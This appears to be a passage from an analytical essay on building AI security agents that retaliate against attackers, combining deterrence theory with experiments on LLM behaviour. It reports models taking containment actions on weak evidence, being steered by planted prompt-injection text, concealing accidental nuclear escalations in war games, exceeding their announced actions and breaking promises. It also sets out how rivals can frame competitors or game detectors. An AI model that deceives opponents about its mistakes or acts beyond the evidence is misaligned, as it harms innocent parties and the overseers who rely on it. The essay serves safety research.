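The test is weaker against a patient rival. A rival that attacks in only one period out of ten would go roughly 400 periods and gain about 200 before the agent retaliated. Random retaliation deters this rival because it doesn't depend on how often the rival attacks. If the agent punishes one doubtful alarm in five, each small attack raises the rival's expected penalty by about 5.4, slightly more than the 5 it gains.

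A running score also requires the agent to recognize the same rival each time. *CoopEval*, a comparison of ways to sustain cooperation among language-model agents, found that cooperation based on repeated play deteriorated drastically when the agents' partners varied. Detection has a similar weakness, since a rival that opens a new account for each attack always starts with a score of 1. Baliga and colleagues leave open whether a defender should tolerate constant low-level intrusions and reserve deterrence for the largest attacks.

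### Checking at random

Random retaliation punishes some innocent parties on evidence the designer already considers weak. If the agent can investigate, it does better to thoroughly check a random sample of doubtful alarms and punish only those it confirms. Suppose it checks one in five and, as in the two-step design, the check confirms 80% of true alarms and 1% of false ones. The margin against disguised attacks is then about 28, nearly as high as with random retaliation, but misfires stay at about 2.

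The best field evidence for unpredictable checks is a randomised trial reported in *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2019). Police stations in Rajasthan, India, either kept their drunk-driving checkpoint at the best location or rotated it among three. Rotating checkpoints cut night accidents by 17% and night deaths by 25%, while fixed ones had no significant effect. J-PAL's summary of the trial, *Deterring Drunk Driving in India*, adds that more frequent checks made the rotating checkpoints more effective but not the fixed ones. Banerjee and colleagues found clear evidence that drivers learned where the police were and responded strategically, as a rival program presumably would.

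Unannounced checks work less well when they are scarce. In *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2004) argued that police should keep their locations secret if there are many officers or the fine is high relative to the benefit of speeding, because drivers then obey the law everywhere. Otherwise, police should announce their locations so that drivers at least obey the law there.

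The same reasoning applies to the agent. If it could check only one doubtful alarm in 20, its margin against disguised attacks would be about 18, too low on any server to deter a rival who stands to gain 20. The owner would do better to announce that the agent checks every doubtful alarm on the most valuable servers, and accept that the others are less protected.

### Attacks in someone else's name

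Imitating a third party exploits a different weakness. The agent detects the attack but blames somebody else for it.

On 9 February 2018, malware hit the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*, by the CCDCOE, a cyber-defence centre in Estonia, describes code that seemed designed to match the fingerprint of Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group. The UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020) attributes the attack to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, and says the GRU tried to pose as North Korean and Chinese hackers.

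American officials were blaming Russia in the press within about two weeks, according to a news report that Baliga and colleagues cite. The formal accusation came 32 months after the attack, in an indictment that the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (2020) dates to 15 October 2020. An agent that retaliated within minutes would have had little evidence except what had been planted.

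Baliga and colleagues extended their model to ask whom an attacker will imitate. Here only one attacker can imitate others, and it chooses how often to pose as each. In Proposition 6, they find that, other things being equal, it will more often imitate a party that is more aggressive, easier to detect, easier to identify or easier to imitate. If North Korea attacks often, and its attacks usually leave recognisable traces, a defender who finds those traces will hardly suspect anyone else. North Korea was already highly suspect in 2018 because it had earlier hacked Sony Pictures.

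The proposition assumes a defender who weighs up the suspects. An agent that always punishes whoever the evidence implicates may ignore reputations, so the imitator only has to find the party whose traces it can copy best. That party could be a well-behaved firm with distinctive, widely studied software.

Imitation also gives guilty parties an excuse. Baliga and colleagues quote the observation that China's reputation encourages other attackers to work through Chinese computers, which lets Chinese attackers deny responsibility. They think fear of such false flags helps explain why the United States has seemed reluctant to retaliate for attacks traced to China.

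Their Example 1 shows how far this reluctance can spread when the defender has made no commitment. In it, Iran is the defender, and Israel and Saudi Arabia each get a chance to attack in a third of periods. Iran retaliates only when it is more than 75% sure who is guilty. At first, it misses a third of Israeli attacks and recognises the rest. Saudi attacks may go unnoticed, look Israeli or be unmistakably Saudi. Israel attacks at 80% of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50%.

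Iran then starts detecting the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but they look Saudi. Iran can no longer be sure who is behind attacks that look Saudi, so it stops retaliating for them, and Saudi Arabia attacks at every opportunity. The extra Saudi attacks also make Iran less sure who is behind attacks that look Israeli. In the end, Iran retaliates against nobody, and Israel and Saudi Arabia attack whenever they can.

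Deterrence would not break down in this way if the agent were committed to its rule. If Iran were bound to its original rule, the attack rates would stay at 80% and 50%, because each country would face the same risk of punishment for its own attacks as before. But to preserve deterrence this way, Iran would mistakenly punish Saudi Arabia for about 89 Israeli attacks over 1,000 periods.

### Turning the penalty on a competitor

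The imitator may want that third party to suffer. Suppose a rival imitates a competitor so well that the agent blames the competitor for 60% of the attacks it detects. The rival's own chance of punishment is 0.9 × 0.4 = 36%, so its margin is 34, which is still enough to deter an attack that gains it 20. But if a loss of 100 to the competitor is worth 30 to the rival, each attack gains the rival an extra 0.54 × 30 = 16 on average. Its total gain is then about 36, which exceeds the margin, so it attacks.

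A penalty above about 112 would restore deterrence in this case. But if the rival values the competitor's loss at more than about 63% of its amount, a heavier penalty makes attacking more attractive, because it adds more to the damage the rival can inflict than to the risk it runs. The case for severity depends on rivals wanting to avoid the penalty, but here they can also use it against a competitor. They can do this more easily by planting evidence without carrying out a real attack, a method that also appears in tests of AI security agents.

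Repaying innocent victims also helps here, because the rival no longer gets the extra 16 if the agent's side discovers the mistake and repays the competitor in full. The agent could also question the accused party before retaliating. Baliga and colleagues suggest extending their model to let suspects communicate with the defender. Each suspect would say whatever best protected itself, so the defender would learn little from its denials, but could sometimes learn something useful by asking it about the others.

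### Using the delay

Many safeguards take time, and a rival may gain more the longer the agent waits. Suppose an intruder takes data worth 4 an hour until the agent responds. The intruder gains 20 if the agent responds after five hours, and 88, the whole margin, if it responds after 22 hours.

*Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata, 2026) tested whether language models exploit slow retaliation. Two copies of a model played a prisoner's dilemma continuously for 60 seconds, choosing each second whether to cooperate or defect. Mutual cooperation earned each player 3 points, mutual defection earned 1, and defecting against a cooperator earned 5. A change of move took effect and became visible to the other player after a fixed delay of up to 20 seconds. With a five-second delay, a defector could collect about 10 extra points before the other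 player's response took effect.

In the prompts, the experimenters told the agents about the delay and asked them only to maximise their own reward, without suggesting that they exploit the delay. The experimenters ran ten trials at each delay with GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, and measured behaviour over the last 20 seconds.

| Delay | Mutual cooperation | One player exploiting the other |
|---|---|---|
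| None | Highest | Less common |
| 5–10 seconds | Much lower | Most common |
| 15–20 seconds | Partly recovered | Less common again |

Delay can mislead a rival. When one agent defected and its rival did not immediately respond, it wrote that the lack of retaliation "indicates patience and willingness to maintain mutual cooperation", and chose to defect again. A committed agent that is still checking its evidence could give the same impression.

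The partial recovery at long delays is not a reason to prefer slow retaliation. Nishimoto and colleagues attribute it to slower feuds, since a longer delay strengthens the incentive to defect but leaves time for fewer rounds of revenge. The same pattern appeared in a simple model where players mostly play tit-for-tat but sometimes defect, with a probability that rises with the delay.

The experimenters also gave the agents an agreeable, careless and anxious personality, which probably made them quicker to return to cooperation. Both models are well behind the current best, and neither player was committed to retaliating. The study is therefore better evidence that language models notice and use delays than of how much delay a committed agent can safely allow.

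A designer can give the agent time to check and still remove much of what an intruder gains from the delay. The agent can block the intruder's access at once, which stops the gain from growing, and postpone the penalty until it has finished checking. It can also increase the penalty with the length of the attack, and tell the suspect immediately that a check is under way, so that a suspect that is a language model doesn't treat the silence as patience.

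### How much rivals should know

A threat has to be known to deter, but a rival that knows the exact threshold can stay just below it. Hiding the threshold seems like a reasonable compromise, because a rival only needs to know that attacking would probably leave it worse off. Baliga and colleagues note that improving a defender's information without attackers' knowledge can only help the defender. But they consider it unrealistic that attackers would remain completely unaware, and an improvement can't strengthen deterrence if attackers don't know about it.

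Computer scientists study a similar problem called strategic classification, in which people change the information a decision rule uses about them to get the result they want, as when a student retakes a test to get into a university. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) defines the "price of opacity" as the extra prediction error from hiding a rule instead of publishing it, and gives a condition under which hiding it makes decisions worse.

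Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, studied people who cannot see the current rule and respond to a weighted average of past ones. In the worst cases, hiding the rule multiplied the number of mistakes by 1 ÷ (1 − γ), where γ measures how well people remember older rules, so γ = 0.9 means ten times as many mistakes. People who would have no reason to pretend if they could see that they cannot pass may instead disguise themselves based on guesses, and the decision-maker has to learn from the distorted results. These worst-case results apply to a rule that is still being learned, so they are a weaker argument against hiding a trigger that is already fixed.

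The answer also depends on what the rival wants. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) found that a learner does better if it shows its random choices to people who want a favourable decision, but hides them from an adversary who wants it to make mistakes. A thief is like the people seeking a favourable decision, while a vandal or a framer is like the adversary. Even with a thief, the agent should publish only the odds of retaliation. If it revealed in advance which doubtful alarms it would ignore, the thief would wait for one of those to attack.

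Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, describe a rule that can be public without being worth gaming. The decision-maker publishes a probability that rises gradually with the score instead of jumping at a threshold, so a small change in score brings only a small benefit. Suppose an attacker loses 2 units of utility for each point it takes off its detector score, and 100 units if it is retaliated against. If the probability of retaliation rises by no more than two percentage points per point of score, disguise never leaves the attacker better off. The rise from 0 to 100% must then be spread over at least 50 points of the score.

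With a penalty of 25, the rise could span 12.5 points, because rivals would gain less by avoiding the penalty. A severe penalty therefore requires a more gradual rule, which exposes more innocent parties with middling scores to some risk of retaliation.

Braverman and Garg warn that such a rule is unstable without commitment. Once nobody disguises anything, the scores can be trusted again, and the decision-maker would do better to return to a sharp threshold. A committed agent can't switch back, so it can use the rule without this instability.

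An agent can also choose at random between different detectors. Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, note that the best random mixture is never worse than the best single rule, since a mixture can put all its weight on one rule. They argue that the best mixture is strictly better if even the best single rule makes mistakes and there are two equally good rules that nobody can game at the same time. Their proof assumes that a rule always becomes less accurate when people adapt to it. That is reasonable when only attackers adapt, but innocent firms may also change their behaviour to avoid false alarms, which they can't do if they don't know which detector the agent will use.

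Rivals still have to believe the published odds. Against disguised attacks, the agent that answers one doubtful alarm in five has a margin of about 31, so a rival that stands to gain 20 must be at least 64% confident that the agent is bound to its rule to be deterred. As with a published list of evidence, outsiders could test the agent with staged attacks. They could report how often it responded without revealing which features it used to recognize the attacks.

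## How current AI models behave when they can retaliate

The safeguards discussed so far are rules that a designer fixes in advance. Tests of AI security agents suggest that a simpler design, giving a language model the logs and the power to act, would often fail because the model would act on weak evidence. War games and simple economic games add some evidence on how models threaten, punish and forgive, but none of these experiments required a model to retaliate when a fallible detector was triggered.

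### Acting before checking

*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) had four models defend a simulated computer network. Each could search logs, read alerts and emails, and take three kinds of containment action: isolating a machine, blocking an internet domain and resetting a user's account. Meanwhile, another language model attacked the network, moving from a phishing email to stolen credentials and finally to an attempt to take data out. Each defending model played 40 episodes and had 15 steps in each. The figures below come from the latest version of the paper and differ from those in earlier versions.

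| Model | Episodes with any containment | Episodes with a wrong containment action | Containment actions taken after fetching trusted evidence about the target | Average step of first containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 37.5% | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 54.2% | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 42.9% | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 39.2% | 10.6 |

When they acted, all four models identified the real threat, but they often also shut down harmless machines or domains. Barnes concludes that the models can detect attacks but lack restraint, and describes Sonnet 4.5 as partly calibrated because it investigated longest and made mistakes in the fewest episodes.

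That credit seems too generous, because waiting longer made Sonnet less likely to act but not much more accurate when it did. Sonnet took a wrong action in 72% of the episodes in which it acted, compared with 70% for DeepSeek, 77% for Gemini and 82.5% for GPT-5.2. Its overall figure is lower mostly because it did nothing in 15 episodes, and in all of those the attacker got as far as taking data. The ratio of wrong actions to correct ones was nearly the same for every model, between 0.42 and 0.44.

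OpenSec calls the share of episodes with at least one wrong action the "false positive rate", which is easy to confuse with the false-alarm rate in the deterrence margin. Every episode included a real attack, so the experiment cannot show how often a model would misfire when no attack was under way. An episode counts as wrong even if the model isolated the right machine along with one harmless machine, so a rate of 82.5% doesn't mean that 82.5% of the actions were wrong.

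Containment is also much milder than retaliation. The models shut down parts of the network they were defending, usually in ways a technician could undo, and the prompt listed every containment tool with an example of its use. A model might require more evidence before punishing an outsider, but a designer would need to test that, since the models readily acted without evidence here.

Later results weaken the hope that better models will solve the problem. *The OpenSec Incident Response Calibration Index* (2026), a February leaderboard, covers six models, which took a wrong action in 45% to 97.5% of episodes. The range stayed the same when the test grew to eight models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fetched trusted evidence before 72.2% of its containment actions, the best score of the eight and far above Sonnet 4.5's 39.2%. But it acted in every episode and took a wrong action in 92.5% of them. Claude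 Opus 4.6 took a wrong action in 97.5%.

Sonnet 4.6's results suggest that a model could meet an evidence requirement without finding any reason to act. The test checks only whether the model looked up trusted evidence about a machine before isolating it, so a model can pass by reading a log that shows nothing suspicious. A useful requirement has to depend on what the evidence shows, and a separate program should enforce it. Even a gate that only checked whether the model had looked would have blocked 46% to 62.5% of the containment actions by the first four models, though some of those actions were correct.

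### Planted evidence and harmless alerts

Every OpenSec scenario also contained text the attacker had planted to steer the defender. Crude instructions to ignore previous orders rarely worked, but text that looked like ordinary security material worked more often. In 15% to 25% of episodes, the first four models made a tool call that included a name found only in the planted text, though some of those calls may have been harmless log searches.

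A rival could use the same trick to make the agent retaliate against a competitor. Suppose one in five planted messages leads the agent to impose the illustration's penalty of 100 on whomever the message names. The competitor then loses an average of 20 per message. If the rival values those losses at 30% of their amount, each message is worth an average of 6 to the rival. The rival hasn't attacked anybody, so the deterrence margin doesn't apply to the rival unless the agent can trace the message.

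Tests that include harmless cases give better evidence on false alarms. *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) tested a security agent built at Amazon Web Services on 794 cases derived from 129 patterns of real incidents. The agent recognised 97.1% of the real attacks and dismissed 73.4% of the false positives, but wrongly treated the rest, about a quarter, as real.

An agent like this would be a poor trigger but a useful second check. If it reviewed every alarm in the illustration, and its errors were independent of the detector's, detection would fall from 90% to about 87%, and misfires would fall from 20 to about 5 per 1,000 quiet periods. The margin would fall from 88 to about 87. If an attack occurred in one period in 1,000, the share of triggers that were real would rise from 4% to 14%, but most of the punishment would still fall on the innocent.

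The check would probably help less against attacks that leave few obvious traces. *SecRespond* (2026) gave 23 models the disk contents of hacked machines and a security product's reports. The models reliably found the problems the alerts pointed to but had trouble finding intrusions that set off no alert, and no model fully detected and repaired the damage on any of the ten machines. A model that mostly follows alerts will miss what the detector misses, so the assumption of independence above is optimistic.

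### Nuclear threats between models

OpenSec's attacker follows a fixed sequence, so it cannot be deterred. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) studied models that could respond to threats. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, both models announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

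Threats usually failed to make the other side back down. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of 268 nuclear-level actions, a category that starts at announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration. They de-escalated after 18% of actual nuclear strikes, though an appendix gives a different count of 4 in 28, or 14%. Explicit conditional threats ("if you do this, we will do that") led to de-escalation on the next turn in 77 of 285 cases, or 27%.

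Payne reports that the few successes came from models that had already shown they would follow through. This fits the case for commitment, but the figures support it only weakly. GPT-5.2 made 241 conditional threats and often failed to carry them out, while Claude made 34 and followed through more often, yet their success rates were almost the same, at 27% and 29%. GPT-5.2 also had the highest success rate of the three models after nuclear strikes, two in seven, perhaps because its earlier restraint made the strikes surprising.

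The games as a whole give better evidence that reputation mattered. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 consistently promised restraint and showed it, the other models pressed their advantage, and GPT-5.2 lost all four games. With a deadline, it became far more aggressive and won six of eight. Gemini twice cited GPT-5.2's record of restraint just before GPT-5.2 escalated to the top of the escalation ladder. Both times, a simulated accident added the final step.

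When a designer softens a threat with safeguards, a rival model may treat them as weakness, attack, and then receive the full penalty that the designer hoped never to impose. In the illustration, an agent that acts on every alarm lets two attacks in a row go unpunished only 1% of the time, compared with about 6% for an agent that abstains on doubtful alarms. If the agent answers one doubtful alarm in five, a rival that disguises its attacks has a 46% chance of going unpunished for the first two. A rival that relies on its own experience over the published odds may then conclude that the agent is bluffing.

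Softening the penalty is safer in this respect than making retaliation rarer, because the rival sees a response each time. When the threat works, though, there are no attacks to answer, and retaliating after false alarms teaches an innocent rival that good behaviour doesn't protect it. The staged attacks suggested earlier are a better way to show that the agent follows through.

Payne's games differ greatly from a committed agent's situation. The 25% figure has no baseline, since Payne doesn't compare it with how often opponents eased off after milder actions. It also measures whether threats stopped a conflict already under way, not whether they would have prevented one. The rules discouraged backing down by giving territory to the side that escalated further. A model that backed down also had no assurance that its opponent would spare it, whereas a committed agent with a good detector gives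 its rival that assurance.

### Accidents that nobody explained

The simulation also included something close to a misfire. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the computer would replace it with a more extreme one. The computer notified only the model whose action had changed. These replacements happened on 46 turns, in 18 of the 21 games.

Although prompted to consider revealing the accident, none of the affected models told its opponent that the escalation was unintended. Some planned to exploit it, and one Gemini player expected to benefit from looking more reckless than it was. The opponents treated the accidents as deliberate, which Payne compares to people's tendency to attribute others' actions to their character and overlook their circumstances.

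A designer therefore shouldn't rely on a model to tell the innocent target of a misfire that the retaliation was a mistake. The agent's rule can require a notice, along with the compensation discussed earlier, whenever a review finds an error. The target may not believe a notice that comes without payment, because a deliberate attacker would also like to call its attack an accident.

Models also deviated from their announcements on purpose. Claude's actions at low levels of escalation matched its announcements 84% of the time, but its actions at the highest levels went beyond what it had announced 60% of the time. A graduated response limits the harm of a false alarm only if the agent cannot skip steps, so describing the steps in a prompt and letting the model choose among them would be risky.

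A model's choice may also change from one run to the next. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models each prompt in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* five times, shuffling the order of the answer options. On prompts about escalation, a model chose the same answer all five times in only 43% of cases. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear threats or strikes most often when advising North Korea. Jensen and colleagues also cite *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), in which some models recommended a strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English.

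Some disagreement is reasonable, because the scenarios were deliberately ambiguous and had no correct answer. But a designer who leaves retaliation decisions to such a model gets a random response with odds the designer didn't set. Rivals can't know the odds if the odds depend on the language of the prompt or on which side the model is on.

### Punishing and forgiving in simple games

Some experiments suggest that models can punish in proportion and then stop. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had Gemini Pro agents play competing producers whose profits fell as total output rose. In a two-player game, both agents gradually cut their output from 5 to 3.75, the level that maximised their joint profit. In round 6 the experimenters raised one player's output to 5.625, and the other agent retaliated by producing 5. In round 7 the experimenters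 cut the first player's output to 2.5, and the other agent went back to 3.75.

The profit formula shows how little this retaliation asked of the agent. With x for its own output and y for the other player's, its profit was

x × (15 − x − y)

When the other player produced 5.625, the agent earned 21.9 by producing 5 and would have earned 21.1 by staying at 3.75. The punishment reduced the other player's earnings by about 7 but increased the agent's own. Profitable retaliation needs no commitment, so the result doesn't show that a model would carry out a threat at its own expense.

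Forgiving was also easy for the agent, because the other player had just made up most of its loss. When that player cut its output to 2.5 in round 7, the agent's profit rose to 32.8, compared with the usual 28.1. The extra 4.7 repaid three quarters of the 6.25 that the agent had lost in round 6. The experimenters had imposed both the offence and the repayment. A sample prompt for another game in the study told agents to punish anyone who exploited them, so this agent may have retaliated because of a similar instruction.

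Yao and colleagues also found that the agents cooperated less towards the last round. Their model of the agents turns punishment off in that round because punishing can no longer influence anything. A rival that foresees this can wait until then to attack. Binding the agent to carry out its threat would remove that opportunity.

Other models hardly retaliate. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) put language-model agents in groups of four that could contribute to a common pot and punish one another. The correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next was close to zero, ranging from −0.13 to 0.12 depending on the size of the model. Some agents started punishing the most generous contributor in the first round, before anyone had done anything to deserve it. The option to punish lowered the agents' final contributions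 by between 0.25 and 2.3 tokens, whereas it raised contributions by about 12 tokens in the human experiment that the study copied.

That kind of punishment has a negative deterrence margin, because good behaviour makes it more likely. Language models also do not consistently forgive quickly. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) cites earlier studies in which trust was hard to restore after a betrayal, among both people and models. A designer who wants a particular mix of punishment and forgiveness will have to write it into the rule.

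### Promises, contracts and readable code

A designer might try to bind a model by having it promise to retaliate, but models often break their announcements. In one trial by Ufeoshi and colleagues, Claude proposed mutual cooperation and then defected. In a public-goods game by Shi and colleagues, Claude broke all its announcements in the first round but only 8% in the tenth, so a rival that tested the agent once could easily misjudge how reliable its announcements are.

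Outsiders can also talk models out of their promises. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tested this in simulated workplace chats, where only the person the agent owed should have been able to release it. Larger models and those that reason before answering dropped their promises when anyone directly told them to. Nearly all models also resumed a promise on a bystander's word. A threat that worked this way would be unsafe, because a rival could cancel the retaliation and a stranger could restart it.

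Binding commitments therefore cannot depend on the model's judgment. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), models negotiated contracts about trades and points before playing a game. Some contracts became code that made the agreed transfer automatically when a player attempted a specified move. Others stayed in ordinary language, and a language model judged what they required. The coded version resembles an agent committed to a fixed rule, but the agents committed to transfers instead of punishments. The game also recorded each move exactly, so false alarms could not trigger the code.

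*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) came closer to the ideal of a threat that rivals can inspect. Models submitted programs that played for them, and each side could read the other's code. Both cooperative and deceptive strategies emerged, so a rival that can read the code still has to work out what the program will do.

In other experiments, the language model is the target of retaliation or threats. The opponents in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) include a script called grim trigger, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever. It detects defections without error and always retaliates. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) tested ways to give models the surrogate goals described earlier. Additional training and a three-step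 prompting procedure worked about equally well at making models treat threats against the surrogate goal like threats against the original goal.

No published experiment appears to combine a binding threat, a detector that makes mistakes and rivals that can choose whether to attack. The security tests and crisis simulations also predate the models released since August 2026, which may behave differently. Experimenters could fill much of the gap with a fairly simple extension of existing designs. They could script a player to follow grim trigger or a milder rule with a 2% false-alarm rate, tell the models the rule, and vary the safeguards to see which rivals attack.

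Tests of a retaliating agent would need many episodes in which nothing happens. An agent with a false-alarm rate of 2% has a 45% chance of getting through 40 quiet episodes without a misfire, so it could easily pass a test the size of OpenSec. It would take about 150 quiet episodes without a misfire to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 2%, and about 1,500 to show that it is below the 0.2% assumed for confident alarms.
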